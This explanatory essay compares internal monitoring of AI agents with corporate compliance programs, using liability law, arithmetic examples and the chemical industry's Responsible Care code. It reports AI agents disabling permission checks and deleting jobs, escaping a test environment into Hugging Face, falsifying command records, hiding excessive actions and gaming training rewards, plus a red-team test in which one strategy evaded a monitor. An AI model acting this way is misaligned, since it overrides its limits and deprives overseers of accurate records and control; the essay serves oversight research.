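# Telling credible internal monitoring of AI agents from cosmetic compliance

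## What internal monitoring of AI agents is and what makes compliance cosmetic

Internal monitoring of AI agents means recording what AI systems do inside a company and checking those records for harm or broken rules. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or other software. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that train the most capable models, both say they monitor the agents working for their own staff. Outsiders mostly see only these claims, and to them, monitoring that stops harm can look much the same as monitoring that mainly protects the company. Lawyers who study corporate misconduct have worked on a version of this problem for decades.

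### An agent's working day

An AI agent works through an assignment in a series of steps, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. To find out why a program keeps crashing, for example, an agent might open files, run a command, read the error, edit the code, start a job on the company's computers and look at the result. It can also start other agents, called subagents, and hand them parts of the work. Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that its staff often used the model for tasks lasting an hour or a day. By August, Claude models were writing a "large majority" of the code that the company merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

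Some of these agents have access to critical resources. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the systems that run safety tests, the code behind live products and the ability to launch training runs. It adds that agents used inside a company may have fewer guardrails than the public versions.

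An agent with such access can do damage without bad intentions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, describes a case from the company's report. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No monitor covered the employee's sessions or the subagents, so staff learned of the deletion from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted the others by mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

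Staff check much of what agents produce. Anthropic's employees know the model's usual errors and have reason to look for them. But checking finished code doesn't involve reading the many steps that led to it, and an agent would save little labor if a person had to read every step. Companies therefore use other software for most of this reading.

### From transcript to response

Internal monitoring relies on transcripts. Each transcript records what an agent saw and did in one run and, where available, its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads the transcripts and flags suspicious ones. People then examine the flagged transcripts and decide what to do. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* outlines this process.

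In an example from Anthropic's April update, a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. When traffic is heavy, that is far too much for people to read, so a second stage removes common kinds of false alarm. It discarded 95% of this monitor's flags. Software then summarized the rest, and researchers read on the order of 50 transcripts a week across the whole system. When researchers find something strange, they report it on the company's internal messaging system. Staff then decide how much effort to put into investigating, and may undo what the agent did, search for similar actions, patch a security hole or change how the company trains its models.

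The pipeline can miss a violation at any of these stages. The monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of cluster jobs, but neither reached a person through the pipeline. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage prioritized behavior that could lead to a catastrophe. Both deletions still went against what the user wanted, and the company says it would have liked the pipeline to surface them.

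All of this is offline monitoring, meaning the review comes after the agent has acted, but speed still matters. On July 28, 2026, security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, flagged data leaving one of its systems through the anonymity network Tor. AISI reports that staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon stopped all related tests. By then the agent had submitted a malicious code change to a real public software project. Only a control that runs before the action could have prevented that. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one such control, a classifier for the company's test environments that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

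### Developers, deployers and outsiders

A developer is a company that trains AI models, and it often runs them as agents inside its own business. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) uses the term internal deployment for a system that only the developing organization can access and use. A deployer is an organization that runs agents built on a model someone else trained. For example, the Japanese company Rakuten has used Claude since March 2025 to speed up software development and to run agents across its business, according to *Working at the frontier*, a customer story by its supplier, Anthropic. A deployer is responsible for monitoring its own agents, and as a customer it must also judge the developer's claims from outside.

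Regulators, customers, investors and the public have different information about a company's internal agents. Under a California law, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services their own summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A customer can study the agents it runs, but this tells it little about what the supplier's internal agents do. Investors and the public depend on news of incidents and on published reports, which the company may have redacted.

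Researchers who try to measure agent use from outside see only part of it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools made for agents, compares the available methods. Counts of public tools miss the private ones. Usage data held by the companies that supply models and agents give the widest view, but these companies' monitoring probably misses the highest-stakes uses too.

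Companies occasionally give an outside reviewer more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, access to their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought. They also gave METR private information on how they monitored agents, but the public received only the part the companies approved for release.

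### Working programs and cosmetic ones

Monitoring is one part of what lawyers call a compliance program, which is meant to prevent and detect violations within a company. The program also includes internal policies, training, reporting channels and discipline. The standard American form comes from federal guidelines for sentencing organizations. It has a written code of conduct, steps to teach the code to employees, monitoring and auditing systems, a channel for staff to report violations without fear of reprisal, and a senior person in charge. A developer's program for agents has similar parts, such as written limits on what an agent may do, the monitoring pipeline, and a way for employees to report odd behavior.

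A compliance program is cosmetic if it lowers a company's liability or improves its reputation without reducing violations. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec named this failure in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), which argued that internal compliance structures may largely serve "a window-dressing function" of this kind. She wrote that the outward signs of an effective program are "easily mimicked", and that courts and regulators have trouble establishing whether a program really works, especially after the fact.

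The definition depends on effects, not motives. Krawiec accepted that most corporate managers are sincerely committed to preventing violations. A sincere safety team can still run a cosmetic program if its monitor never covers the dangerous work or if nobody acts on the flags. AI companies can often supply evidence of good intentions, but that evidence does not show that their monitoring is credible.

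A program can prevent violations, find them after the fact, or shield the company from blame, and one program may do all three. Anthropic's response to a series of security incidents in the summer of 2026 is an example. A new classifier prevents some escapes from test environments. The company also ran monitors over transcripts of recent tests and found several misconfigured sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain agents. It then published an account of the work, which can reassure customers and regulators whether or not it was written for that purpose. That effect is not improper, but a program becomes cosmetic when all it does is protect the company from blame.

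A count of violations is a poor way to tell credible monitoring from cosmetic compliance, because the count depends on the monitoring. A company that reports no incidents may have well-behaved agents or a monitor that detects nothing. The subagent that deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster would not have appeared in a count of monitor alerts, because no monitor was checking its transcript.

### When a claim tells an outsider something

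Outsiders who cannot inspect a company's monitoring have to judge it from what the company says and shows. Here, a claim is credible if a company with poor monitoring could not make it, or could make it only at a high cost. Even an accurate claim from a company with excellent monitoring may not be credible in this sense, because a careless competitor may be able to make the same claim easily, leaving outsiders unable to tell the two apart.

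A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking that half of all companies monitor their agents well. If every company, good or bad, would announce "we monitor our agents", then hearing the announcement leaves the estimate at one half. Now suppose there is a test that 90% of the good companies would pass and 30% of the poor ones. Among companies that pass, the good ones make up 0.45 out of 0.60, and the estimate rises to 75%. All the information comes from the gap between 90% and 30%. (The percentages are invented.)

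The statement "We monitor our agents" is poor evidence of credible monitoring because a company could truthfully make it after scanning one transcript in ten thousand and never opening the results. Adding a number does not always help. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags everything its employees flag, but GovAI objects that this means little if employees catch only the obvious cases.

Published results are harder to fake when the company did not design the test. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring pipeline, and Anthropic published the scores. Of ten attack strategies that a person had devised with moderate effort, the equivalent of 7.5 largely failed to get past the monitor then in use. The best strategy got past it nearly every time. A company with a useless monitor could not have got the first result without improving the monitor or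 influencing the tester. The second result is believable because a company gains little by inventing a weakness, but it is not good evidence that the rest of the system works.

A company still has some control over an outside test. Anthropic's side proposed this exercise. In the wider review of four developers, METR let any participant leave without public notice until that participant had approved the release of its private information. If a fifth company had joined, done badly and left before then, readers would not have known.

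### How far the comparison with human misconduct goes

Much of the research on compliance programs for people also applies to AI agents. Agents, like employees, sometimes conceal what they have done. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was dishonest about excessive measures it had taken, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of the outputs that Anthropic's pipeline examined. A worse case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some learned to falsify the record of their own commands, and Charnock and colleagues report that this affected roughly 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators reviewed. A company monitoring agents, like one monitoring employees, checks its own operations, has a stake in what it finds, and knows far more than anyone outside.

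The first difference between monitoring AI agents and monitoring employees is in the records available. A developer can have something close to a complete log of what its agents read and planned, including half-formed plans. No employer has that for its employees, and investigators of human fraud work from emails and memories. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million stored transcripts for signs that agents had reached the internet, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out. The logs are still incomplete. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts because software environments had restarted or runs had ended early.

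Agents also run in thousands of copies, so a model's bad habit, unlike an employee's, can appear wherever the company uses the model. Anthropic's April update uses this as an argument for monitoring, since a model that misbehaves repeatedly gives the monitor several chances to catch it. Suppose a model meets *n* good opportunities for a serious attack and takes each one independently with probability *p*. The chance of exactly one attack is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is greatest when *p* = 1/*n* and is then about 37% for large *n*. So even at the rate most favorable to a single attack, the model will attack either never or at least twice about 63% of the time.

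The argument is weaker than it sounds, because more than half of that 63% is cases with no attack at all. If a model with this attack rate attacks at all, there is about a 58% chance that it does so only once, and a higher chance at lower rates. Repetition helps catch frequent misbehavior, but it protects much less against a rare, severe act, and not at all if the first attack disables the monitoring.

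The other large difference is punishment. Compliance programs for people rely in part on fear of dismissal or prosecution, but an agent has no job or savings to lose, so developers change the agent or its surroundings instead. In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training after signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. Such corrections can reach every later copy of a model, whereas a disciplinary hearing can't correct a whole workforce.

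If training rewards a model for avoiding the monitor's flags, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the flagged behavior. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses during training to avoid creating that incentive.

Employees are still part of the system because they choose which agents to launch and with what permissions, and they judge the flags. In some cases Anthropic's human reviewers dismissed warnings about training environments as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

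## How liability rules can reward the appearance of monitoring

Companies pay for monitoring partly because they may be held liable when something goes wrong. Since 1991, American federal law has offered lighter punishment to companies with compliance programs. This offer can encourage real monitoring or only the appearance of it, depending on what a company must do to qualify.

### How American law came to reward compliance programs

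Under the traditional rule, a company is criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs, even when they break company policy or disobey direct instructions. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) cites a court ruling that no compliance program, "however extensive", shields a company from this liability.

Defense contractors pressed for a softer rule. After a whistleblower exposed fraud and kickbacks in the mid-1980s, 55 contractors agreed to write codes of conduct, train their staff, open hotlines and disclose violations voluntarily. According to Krawiec, this largely fended off federal regulators. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes federal sentencing guidelines, was then working on rules for organizations, and its early drafts had no discount for compliance programs. One draft scaled the punishment to the company's blame, and another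 based it on the social harm and the odds of detection. The Commission judged both unworkable. Business groups lobbied hard for a discount, the contractors' representatives testified about their own scheme, and the 1991 guidelines closely resembled that scheme.

Under these guidelines a judge starts from a base fine, which reflects the seriousness of the offense, the company's gain or the loss it caused. The judge then multiplies it by a number between 0.05 and 4 that depends on a culpability score. The score rises if senior managers took part or the company has offended before. It falls if the company reported the crime, cooperated or had an "effective" program. The often-quoted 95% reduction applies only at the lowest multiplier. A program alone takes three points off the score, which can cut the fine by up to 60%, according to Krawiec.

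*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Soltes, 2018) reports an example from the law professor Frank Bowman, in which employees of a company with more than 5,000 staff cause a $10 million loss. The company's fine range is $20–40 million without an effective compliance program and $4–8 million with one. This 80% cut is larger than Krawiec's figure for the program credit alone, so other parts of the score presumably differ too.

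Judges almost never granted the credit. Krawiec found only two organizations that received it between 1994 and 2001. The bigger reward comes earlier, when prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. In 1999 Deputy Attorney General Eric Holder sent prosecutors a memo on the factors to weigh, and it favored companies that had policed themselves. Arlen (2012) describes in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* how prosecutors then increasingly chose not to prosecute such companies, especially those that reported the crime and cooperated. Many avoided conviction by agreeing to pay penalties and make reforms.

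Large companies benefit most from this discretion. Laufer (1999) noted in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* that small private businesses accounted for more than 95% of corporate convictions each year, while most cases against large public companies went through civil or administrative proceedings. For a company the size of a leading AI developer, the charging decision probably matters more than the sentencing formula.

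### What a court can see

The discount is for "effective" programs, but Krawiec points out that programs are easy to mimic. A judge can see the parts of a program and knows it failed to prevent at least one violation, but can't see how many it did prevent. If the visible parts are enough to earn the discount, a company that profits from misconduct can buy those parts and continue the misconduct.

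Krawiec argued that even companies whose managers and culture already discourage misconduct add more compliance structures, whether or not they do any good, because any large organization will eventually have a violation and the law treats a company harshly if it then lacks the usual structures.

She compared the law to an incomplete contract. Lawmakers leave "effective" largely undefined, and other people work out its meaning over years of advice and litigation. Many of them are companies that want the discount, or lawyers, consultants and compliance staff who earn their living from compliance structures, so the meaning they settle on tends to serve their interests.

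The sociologist Lauren Edelman gave a related account of employment discrimination law, most fully in her book *Working Law* (2016). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but said little about what an employer must do to comply. Employers responded with antidiscrimination policies, special offices and internal grievance procedures, which personnel professionals spread from company to company. Judges first mentioned these structures in their opinions, then treated them as relevant to whether an employer had discriminated, and eventually often deferred to them without asking whether they worked. By then, having a grievance procedure in effect counted as compliance. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the organizations the law regulates help create its content.

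In Edelman's account, managers and judges can all sincerely believe that a fair employer is one with a grievance procedure, whereas Krawiec's company may know that its program is ineffective. Sincere belief makes the problem harder to fix, because exposing a few dishonest companies would not change what courts look for. Similarly, if most developers of AI agents run an AI monitor over their transcripts, a court may come to accept running one as reasonable care, even if it catches very little.

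Laufer saw compliance as a kind of insurance. A company buys just enough to move the legal risk elsewhere, usually onto "wayward" employees, and then has less reason to be careful. He described company lawyers helping prosecutors build cases against individual staff to protect the company. Prosecutors can't charge an AI agent, but a developer could still blame the employee who launched it or the customer who set its permissions.

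### How monitoring creates evidence against the company

Real monitoring is often not the cheaper choice for a company, which makes mimicry a bigger problem. Arlen identified a reason for this in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) and developed it with Kraakman three years later. Monitoring deters some violations, which lowers the company's expected liability, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the remaining ones, which raises it. If the second effect is larger, a company that is liable for every violation can expect to pay less if it doesn't monitor.

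In their example, five employees commit violations when nobody monitors, and each violation has a one-in-five chance of being detected. Monitoring reduces the violations to three but raises the chance of detection to one in two. If the penalty for each detected violation is *F*, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × *F* = *F* without monitoring and 3 × 1/2 × *F* = 1.5*F* with it. The company loses by monitoring whatever the value of *F*, and a higher penalty increases the loss.

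In the next example, a company can also earn a discount. The numbers are invented and leave out the cost of running the monitoring program. Without monitoring, the company has 10 violations a year. The authorities discover 10% of them, and each discovered violation costs $5 million, so the company expects to pay 10 × 0.1 × $5 million = $5 million a year. Real monitoring prevents four violations a year but exposes half of the remaining six, so the expected annual bill triples to 6 × 0.5 × $5 million = $15 million.

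Suppose the law gives an 80% discount to any company that has a program. Real monitoring now costs the company $3 million, less than the original $5 million. But a paper program, which exists only in documents, qualifies for the same discount. With a paper program, the company still has 10 violations and the authorities still discover one, but the bill is $1 million.

Suppose instead that the 80% applies only to violations the company finds and reports itself. The company with real monitoring still pays $3 million, provided it found and reported all three discovered violations itself. A company with a paper program finds nothing and is back to paying $5 million, so real monitoring is the cheapest choice.

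| Discount rule | Paper program | Real monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | $5 million | $15 million |
| 60% off for having a program | $2 million | $6 million |
| 80% off for having a program | $1 million | $3 million |
| 80% off only for violations found and reported | $5 million | $3 million |

The 60% row uses Krawiec's upper figure for the program credit, which helps explain why scholars disagree about the size of the discounts. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, calls the sentencing credits for failed compliance plans "extraordinarily generous". Arlen (2012) finds the guidelines' discounts too small to make companies detect and report crime. Both are right in this example. The 60% discount saves a company with a paper program $3 million even though the program prevents nothing, while a company that monitors properly pays $6 million, $1 million more than if it had no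 program. The discount has to exceed two-thirds before real monitoring is cheaper than having no program, and no discount for merely having a program, however large, makes real monitoring cheaper than a paper program.

Requiring a company to find and report its own violations also gives outsiders more credible evidence, because a company whose monitoring program exists only on paper can't easily point to violations it caught before anyone else did.

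The rule is fragile, though. If the authorities find 10% of the six violations first, the company pays the full price for 0.6 violations and the discounted price for 2.4. The total is $5.4 million, which makes the paper program cheaper again. The rule can also be unfair. In 2010 the Sentencing Commission began to allow program credit for crimes involving senior staff, but only if the company had detected and reported the crime. Arlen considered that condition too blunt, because a company with a sound program that misses one crime gets no credit for the program.

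Arlen and Kraakman preferred high penalties with large reductions for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Those companies would still pay a substantial penalty, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. If a violation does $1 million of harm and half of all violations are discovered, a company that did all three would pay $2 million for each one discovered. On average it would then bear the full cost of the harm its business causes, which gives it a reason to prevent violations as well as report them.

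### Why companies avoid testing their own programs

These liability incentives can also discourage a company from checking whether its program works. Suppose a company suspects it has a paper program but expects to pay only $1 million, because the rule takes 80% off for having a program. If a test shows that the program catches almost nothing, the company can repair it and pay $3 million. Or it can do nothing and risk a prosecutor reading the test results, in which case it could lose the discount and owe $5 million.

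Garrett and Mitchell (2020), in *Testing Compliance*, call this the "compliance trap". Executives may sincerely hope that their program works and still rationally avoid finding out whether it does. Legal risk is one reason, but the staff who built the program may also fear for their reputations if it fails a test, and employees may resent the scrutiny that a serious test requires. Garrett and Mitchell found that almost all Fortune 100 companies publicly described an extensive compliance apparatus, but few disclosed any systematic effort to assess its effects.

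Companies that measure their compliance programs often measure the wrong thing. Soltes cites a survey of compliance officers in which 70% of companies tried to measure their program's impact, and only half of those were reasonably confident they were doing it properly. Most companies judged their training by the share of employees who completed it, which Soltes compares to judging a teacher by how many students hand in the final exam. A developer uses the same kind of measure if it reports how many transcripts its monitor has read but not what the monitor catches.

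Regulators could demand better tests but rarely do. Garrett and Mitchell think some of them have similar reasons for not wanting to know, since a test might show that a program they imposed on a company was a waste of money. After the engineering company Siemens pleaded guilty in a huge bribery case in 2008, it spent four years under outside monitors and emerged with a much-praised compliance program. Reporters later asked for the monitors' reports. The Justice Department opposed the request, arguing in part that the reports would give competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective program. A judge agreed that much of the material was exempt from disclosure, which kept the public from checking whether the program was good and other companies from learning from it.

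Garrett and Mitchell would require companies to report how they test their programs, but would protect the test data and bar the use of those reports in lawsuits. Watchdog groups tend to oppose such protection because companies could use it to hide wrongdoing. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that an earlier version, the legal privilege that many states gave to companies' environmental audits, did not create the right incentives. Protection makes honest testing safer for the company, but people the company has harmed may lose the best evidence of what it knew.

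### Prosecutors ask whether the program works

The main reply to Krawiec is that prosecutors now check more than the paperwork. In 2015 the Justice Department's fraud section hired its first compliance expert, Hui Chen. In February 2017 it published a list of questions for prosecutors called "Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs", which the department has since revised several times. PubKGroup, summarizing one revision, describes the focus as whether a program works "on the ground" and adds that a regional private company need not match the multimillion-dollar program of a Fortune 100 company.

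The 2024 revision of the DOJ's guidance added questions about AI. Global Relay's *The DOJ revises Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs to spotlight new tech* describes most of the changes as concerning new technology and data analytics, and the Volkov Law Group's *DOJ Updates Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* also points to new language on risk assessment. Prosecutors now ask whether a company that uses AI tests that it works as intended, and how quickly the company can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with the company's values. A developer with thousands of agents running inside its own business would have to answer both questions.

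On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) went further and announced guidance for judging compliance programs at companies that "develop, deploy, or use SI". SI stands for "super intelligence", the department's term for advanced AI, as Compliance Week explains in *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026). The guidance directly extends to AI developers and their business customers an arrangement that began with defense contractors, in which a good enough compliance program can lead to lighter treatment.

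How much this helps depends on how often prosecutors judge correctly. Under the rule with 80% off for having a program, if prosecutors recognize a paper program with probability *q* and then refuse the discount, the paper program's expected bill is 1 + 4*q* million dollars. Real monitoring costs $3 million, so prosecutors must recognize more than half of paper programs before real monitoring becomes cheaper. If they also wrongly reject one real program in ten, the expected bill for real monitoring rises to $4.2 million, and they must recognize more than 80% of paper programs. Mistakes about real programs raise the expected bill more because a company that monitors well has more discovered violations to pay for.

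Prosecutors may not be that accurate. Soltes points out that the 2017 document listed questions without saying what a satisfactory answer would be. Many companies and law firms nevertheless treated it as a handbook. Companies can easily prepare for questions they know in advance, and preparing answers could become another visible structure of the kind Edelman described. Prosecutors also see a biased sample. As Garrett and Mitchell note, enforcement starts when something has gone wrong, so a program that prevents violations attracts no attention.

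A separate Justice Department policy of March 10, 2026, comes closer to the rule that a company must find and report violations to earn its discount. It covers all corporate crime except antitrust, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The department will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates and fixes the problem in time, unless certain aggravating circumstances apply, as Manatt's *DOJ’s First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains. A compliance program that exists only on paper finds few violations to disclose, so the policy mostly rewards companies that can detect their own. Arlen and Kraakman would probably object that the policy is too lenient, because a company that escapes all punishment by reporting violations has less reason to prevent them, although it may still face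 civil claims.

All these discounts lose value when the threat of punishment weakens. By October 2026 the Trump administration had dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen (Jaeger, 2026, *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases*). The count doesn't show what share of all cases this was. If companies in the example expected prosecutors to drop half of all cases, every figure in the table would halve. Under the rule for found and reported violations, real monitoring would then save $1 million a year instead of $2 million, and the program could easily cost more than that.

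### When the evidence is an agent's transcript

Arlen and Kraakman's main example was a brokerage that records its brokers' phone calls. The tapes discourage fraud, but the government can subpoena them. In a similar case, investigators used the trading firm Princeton Newport's own trading records and taped calls against it. An agent's transcript is more revealing than a tape because it may include the agent's chain of thought. It could show an agent planning to get around a permission check, followed by a dated flag from the company's monitor. If nobody had read the flag, a prosecutor or plaintiff could argue that the company had the warning in its own files and ignored it.

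By this logic a developer might prefer to monitor less, but it gains less by leaving transcripts unread than a brokerage gains by never recording a call. A developer may store transcripts whether or not anyone monitors them, and an opponent who obtained them in court could search them with an AI model, as Anthropic did with its own after the summer's incidents. If stored transcripts raised the chance of discovery without monitoring from 10% to 40%, the unmonitored company in the example would expect to pay $20 million, and real monitoring at $15 million would be cheaper even without a discount. However, an opponent can obtain the transcripts this way only after a lawsuit begins, and outsiders who never suspect a violation will not bring one.

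A developer may then be tempted to delete the transcripts. But the March 2026 policy still expects companies to retain business records, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. If prosecutors count agent transcripts among those records, a developer that erases them early risks losing lenient treatment.

Since agents have no punishment to fear, monitoring reduces their violations only if the developer acts on what it finds. A developer that monitors closely but changes nothing would have 10 violations, half of them exposed, at a cost of $25 million, the worst result. If monitoring led to a fix that reached every copy of the model and cut violations from 10 to 1, the cost would be $2.5 million, half that of not monitoring, even without a discount. The case for monitoring may therefore be stronger for agents than for employees, but only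 if the developer fixes what it finds.

Arlen and Kraakman also distinguish measures that make a violation harder to commit from measures that make it more likely to be discovered. Only the second kind adds to the company's legal exposure, so their theory suggests that a developer worried about lawsuits will favor software that blocks a dangerous command over software that reviews transcripts afterward. Blocking is often better for safety too, but a developer that never investigates the blocked commands may not learn why its agents keep trying them. Many controls both prevent violations and help reveal them, as Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge. For example, Anthropic's classifier for test environments creates a record whenever it alerts a person to an escape it has blocked.

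The theory does not fit everything developers do. Anthropic disclosed the unmonitored subagent's deletion of cluster jobs, which outsiders would probably never have discovered. The disclosure may have carried little legal risk, since the damage was to the company's own work. Other motives could outweigh the fear of liability. Arlen and Kraakman mention that customers may punish a company that hides a violation, especially if they were the victims. Some managers want the problem fixed. The incentive to stay silent should be strongest when an agent has harmed someone outside the company who does not know the cause.

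## When compliance programs reduced misconduct and when they did not

Some companies that adopted compliance programs did no better than companies without them. Others improved, most clearly when a particular person or group was accountable for the results or when someone outside the company was checking. Much of the best evidence comes from pollution and employment, because American companies must report figures on both to the government every year. For most other kinds of misconduct, researchers can count only the violations that were discovered.

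### Why a count of violations misleads

A good compliance program prevents some violations and detects a larger share of those that still occur. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, such a program raised a company's expected penalties. It can also raise the number of recorded violations, so a company may look worse even though its behavior has improved.

Suppose a program prevents a share *r* of violations and multiplies the detection rate by *k*. Recorded violations fall only if (1 − *r*) × *k* is less than 1, so *r* must be greater than 1 − 1/*k*. The program must therefore prevent more than half of all violations if the detection rate doubles, and more than 80% if it rises fivefold.

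A program that teaches people to hide violations makes *k* smaller than 1, so the count falls even if nobody behaves better. Soltes mentions a program at the chipmaker Intel that was once regarded as best practice. New York's attorney general later said that it had actually taught executives to cover up violations.

Government records also have gaps. The law professor Benjamin van Rooij and the criminologist Melissa Rorie describe several in *How Can We Tell Whether Compliance Programs Work?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). Businesses may tidy up before an inspection. Companies that report their own violations tend to leave out the serious ones for fear of liability. Victims often can't report a violation because they don't know about it, as when companies illegally fix prices and customers pay more. Criminologists call the offenses missing from official records the "dark figure" of crime.

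Companies also choose whether to adopt a program, which can bias comparisons between adopters and other companies. The program will look more effective than it is if careful companies are more likely to adopt one, and useless or harmful if companies adopt one because they are already in trouble. Researchers can reduce this problem by following the same companies before and after adoption, but other things may change at the same time. A new chief executive, for example, might start a compliance program and also dismiss the worst managers.

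An early test of the assumptions behind the federal sentencing guidelines had some of these problems. In 2002, Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers compared companies' ethics programs with their workplace-safety violations. Soltes cites the results as a sign that many programs are window dressing. Government inspectors record these violations, so better detection by the company itself should not have raised the count much. But a general ethics program may have little effect on whether a machine has a safety guard, so the study is a weak test of programs aimed at one specific kind of violation.

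### What companies measure instead

If violations are hard to count, companies can count their compliance activities instead. A 2017 meeting at the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services produced more than 550 possible measures for health-care companies alone. Soltes explains how several common measures can make a program that exists only on paper look real.

The number of employees a company disciplines, for example, means little without information about the violations it didn't punish. A company might report that it punished nine employees for violations last year. This suggests strict enforcement if there were nine violations, but if there were 50, and the nine employees were junior people who brought in little revenue, it suggests that the company protects the people who bring in more.

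Signed policies give a company legal grounds to dismiss someone, but an employee can sign a long document without reading it. Staff surveys may miss people who have seen violations and would rather not discuss them. A whistleblower hotline may get few calls because employees have little to report or because they are afraid to call. Spending more money may improve compliance or only the appearance of it.

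Public statements by executives are hard to judge until something tests them. Goldman Sachs had long told investors that it was dedicated to following the letter and spirit of the law, and anyone who rated the bank by counting its statements about integrity would have rated it highly. In 2010 it paid $550 million to settle charges over how it had marketed an investment, and a shareholder sued, claiming that such statements had been misleading. The bank's lawyers called most of them "puffery".

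Soltes would measure results more directly. To judge a training course, a company would test employees before and after it, drawing the questions at random from one pool so that the second test isn't easier. It would test them again some weeks later and check whether trained employees committed fewer violations than similar untrained ones. But that comparison still relies on the company's own detection, and Soltes concedes that it is weaker evidence of the training's effect if the company misses many violations.

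His advice on software that scans for misconduct is the most relevant to AI agents. Such software finds some violations people would have missed, but can cause people to miss others they would have caught. Employees may stop reporting problems because they assume the software will find them. Investigators may lose time on false alarms, and the company may drop older checks. Soltes would therefore compare all violations found, by any route, in divisions with and without the software. Similarly, a monitor that catches 50 bad actions by agents has achieved less than it seems if engineers check the agents' work less carefully because of it.

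Van Rooij and Rorie agree that company data mostly measure effort. They want researchers to combine that data with observation and interviews of employees, although they admit that academics have trouble getting access to companies. Their work is about how to measure compliance and offers no new estimate of what programs achieve, so it doesn't overturn the older studies of whether programs reduce misconduct. But it is a reason to give the most weight to studies in which the outcome didn't depend on how well the company detected its own violations.

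### The chemical industry's code

Chemical companies launched a program called Responsible Care in October 1989, when the public had largely lost faith in them. Favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, partly because a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. As King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could not repair its reputation alone.

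The industry's trade association required all its members to adopt the program. The program had ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices, but no limits on pollution. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a yearly report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the program, but it had never expelled anyone for doing so.

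King and Lenox tested the program against toxic emissions, which factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and so included three years before the program began. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and added up each facility's emissions. Then, for each industry and year, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would be expected to emit:

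*E*\* = α + β₁*s* + β₂*s*²

Here *s* is the facility's size, based on its number of employees, and α, β₁ and β₂ are estimated from the data. The difference between actual and expected emissions, *E* − *E*\*, shows whether a facility is dirtier or cleaner than others of its kind. King and Lenox standardized these differences, averaged them across each company's facilities, and measured how much each company's score improved from year to year.

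Companies that were dirty for their size and industry were more likely to be members. From 1990 on, members improved more slowly than comparable non-members, by 0.045 points a year, or about a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This second method relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, so it is a weak test. King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the program did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster than non-members.

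In a comparison of total emissions before and after the program began, the yearly rate of improvement rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. The size of this gap depends on the method. In one analysis, which followed individual facilities, the rate rose by about 11 points among members and 19 among non-members.

King and Lenox's explanation is that membership protected poor performers. After an accident, a member could cite the program as evidence that it had followed accepted practice, even if it had changed nothing. Krawiec feared this kind of mimicry, but in this case outsiders could compare the claims with emissions data. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

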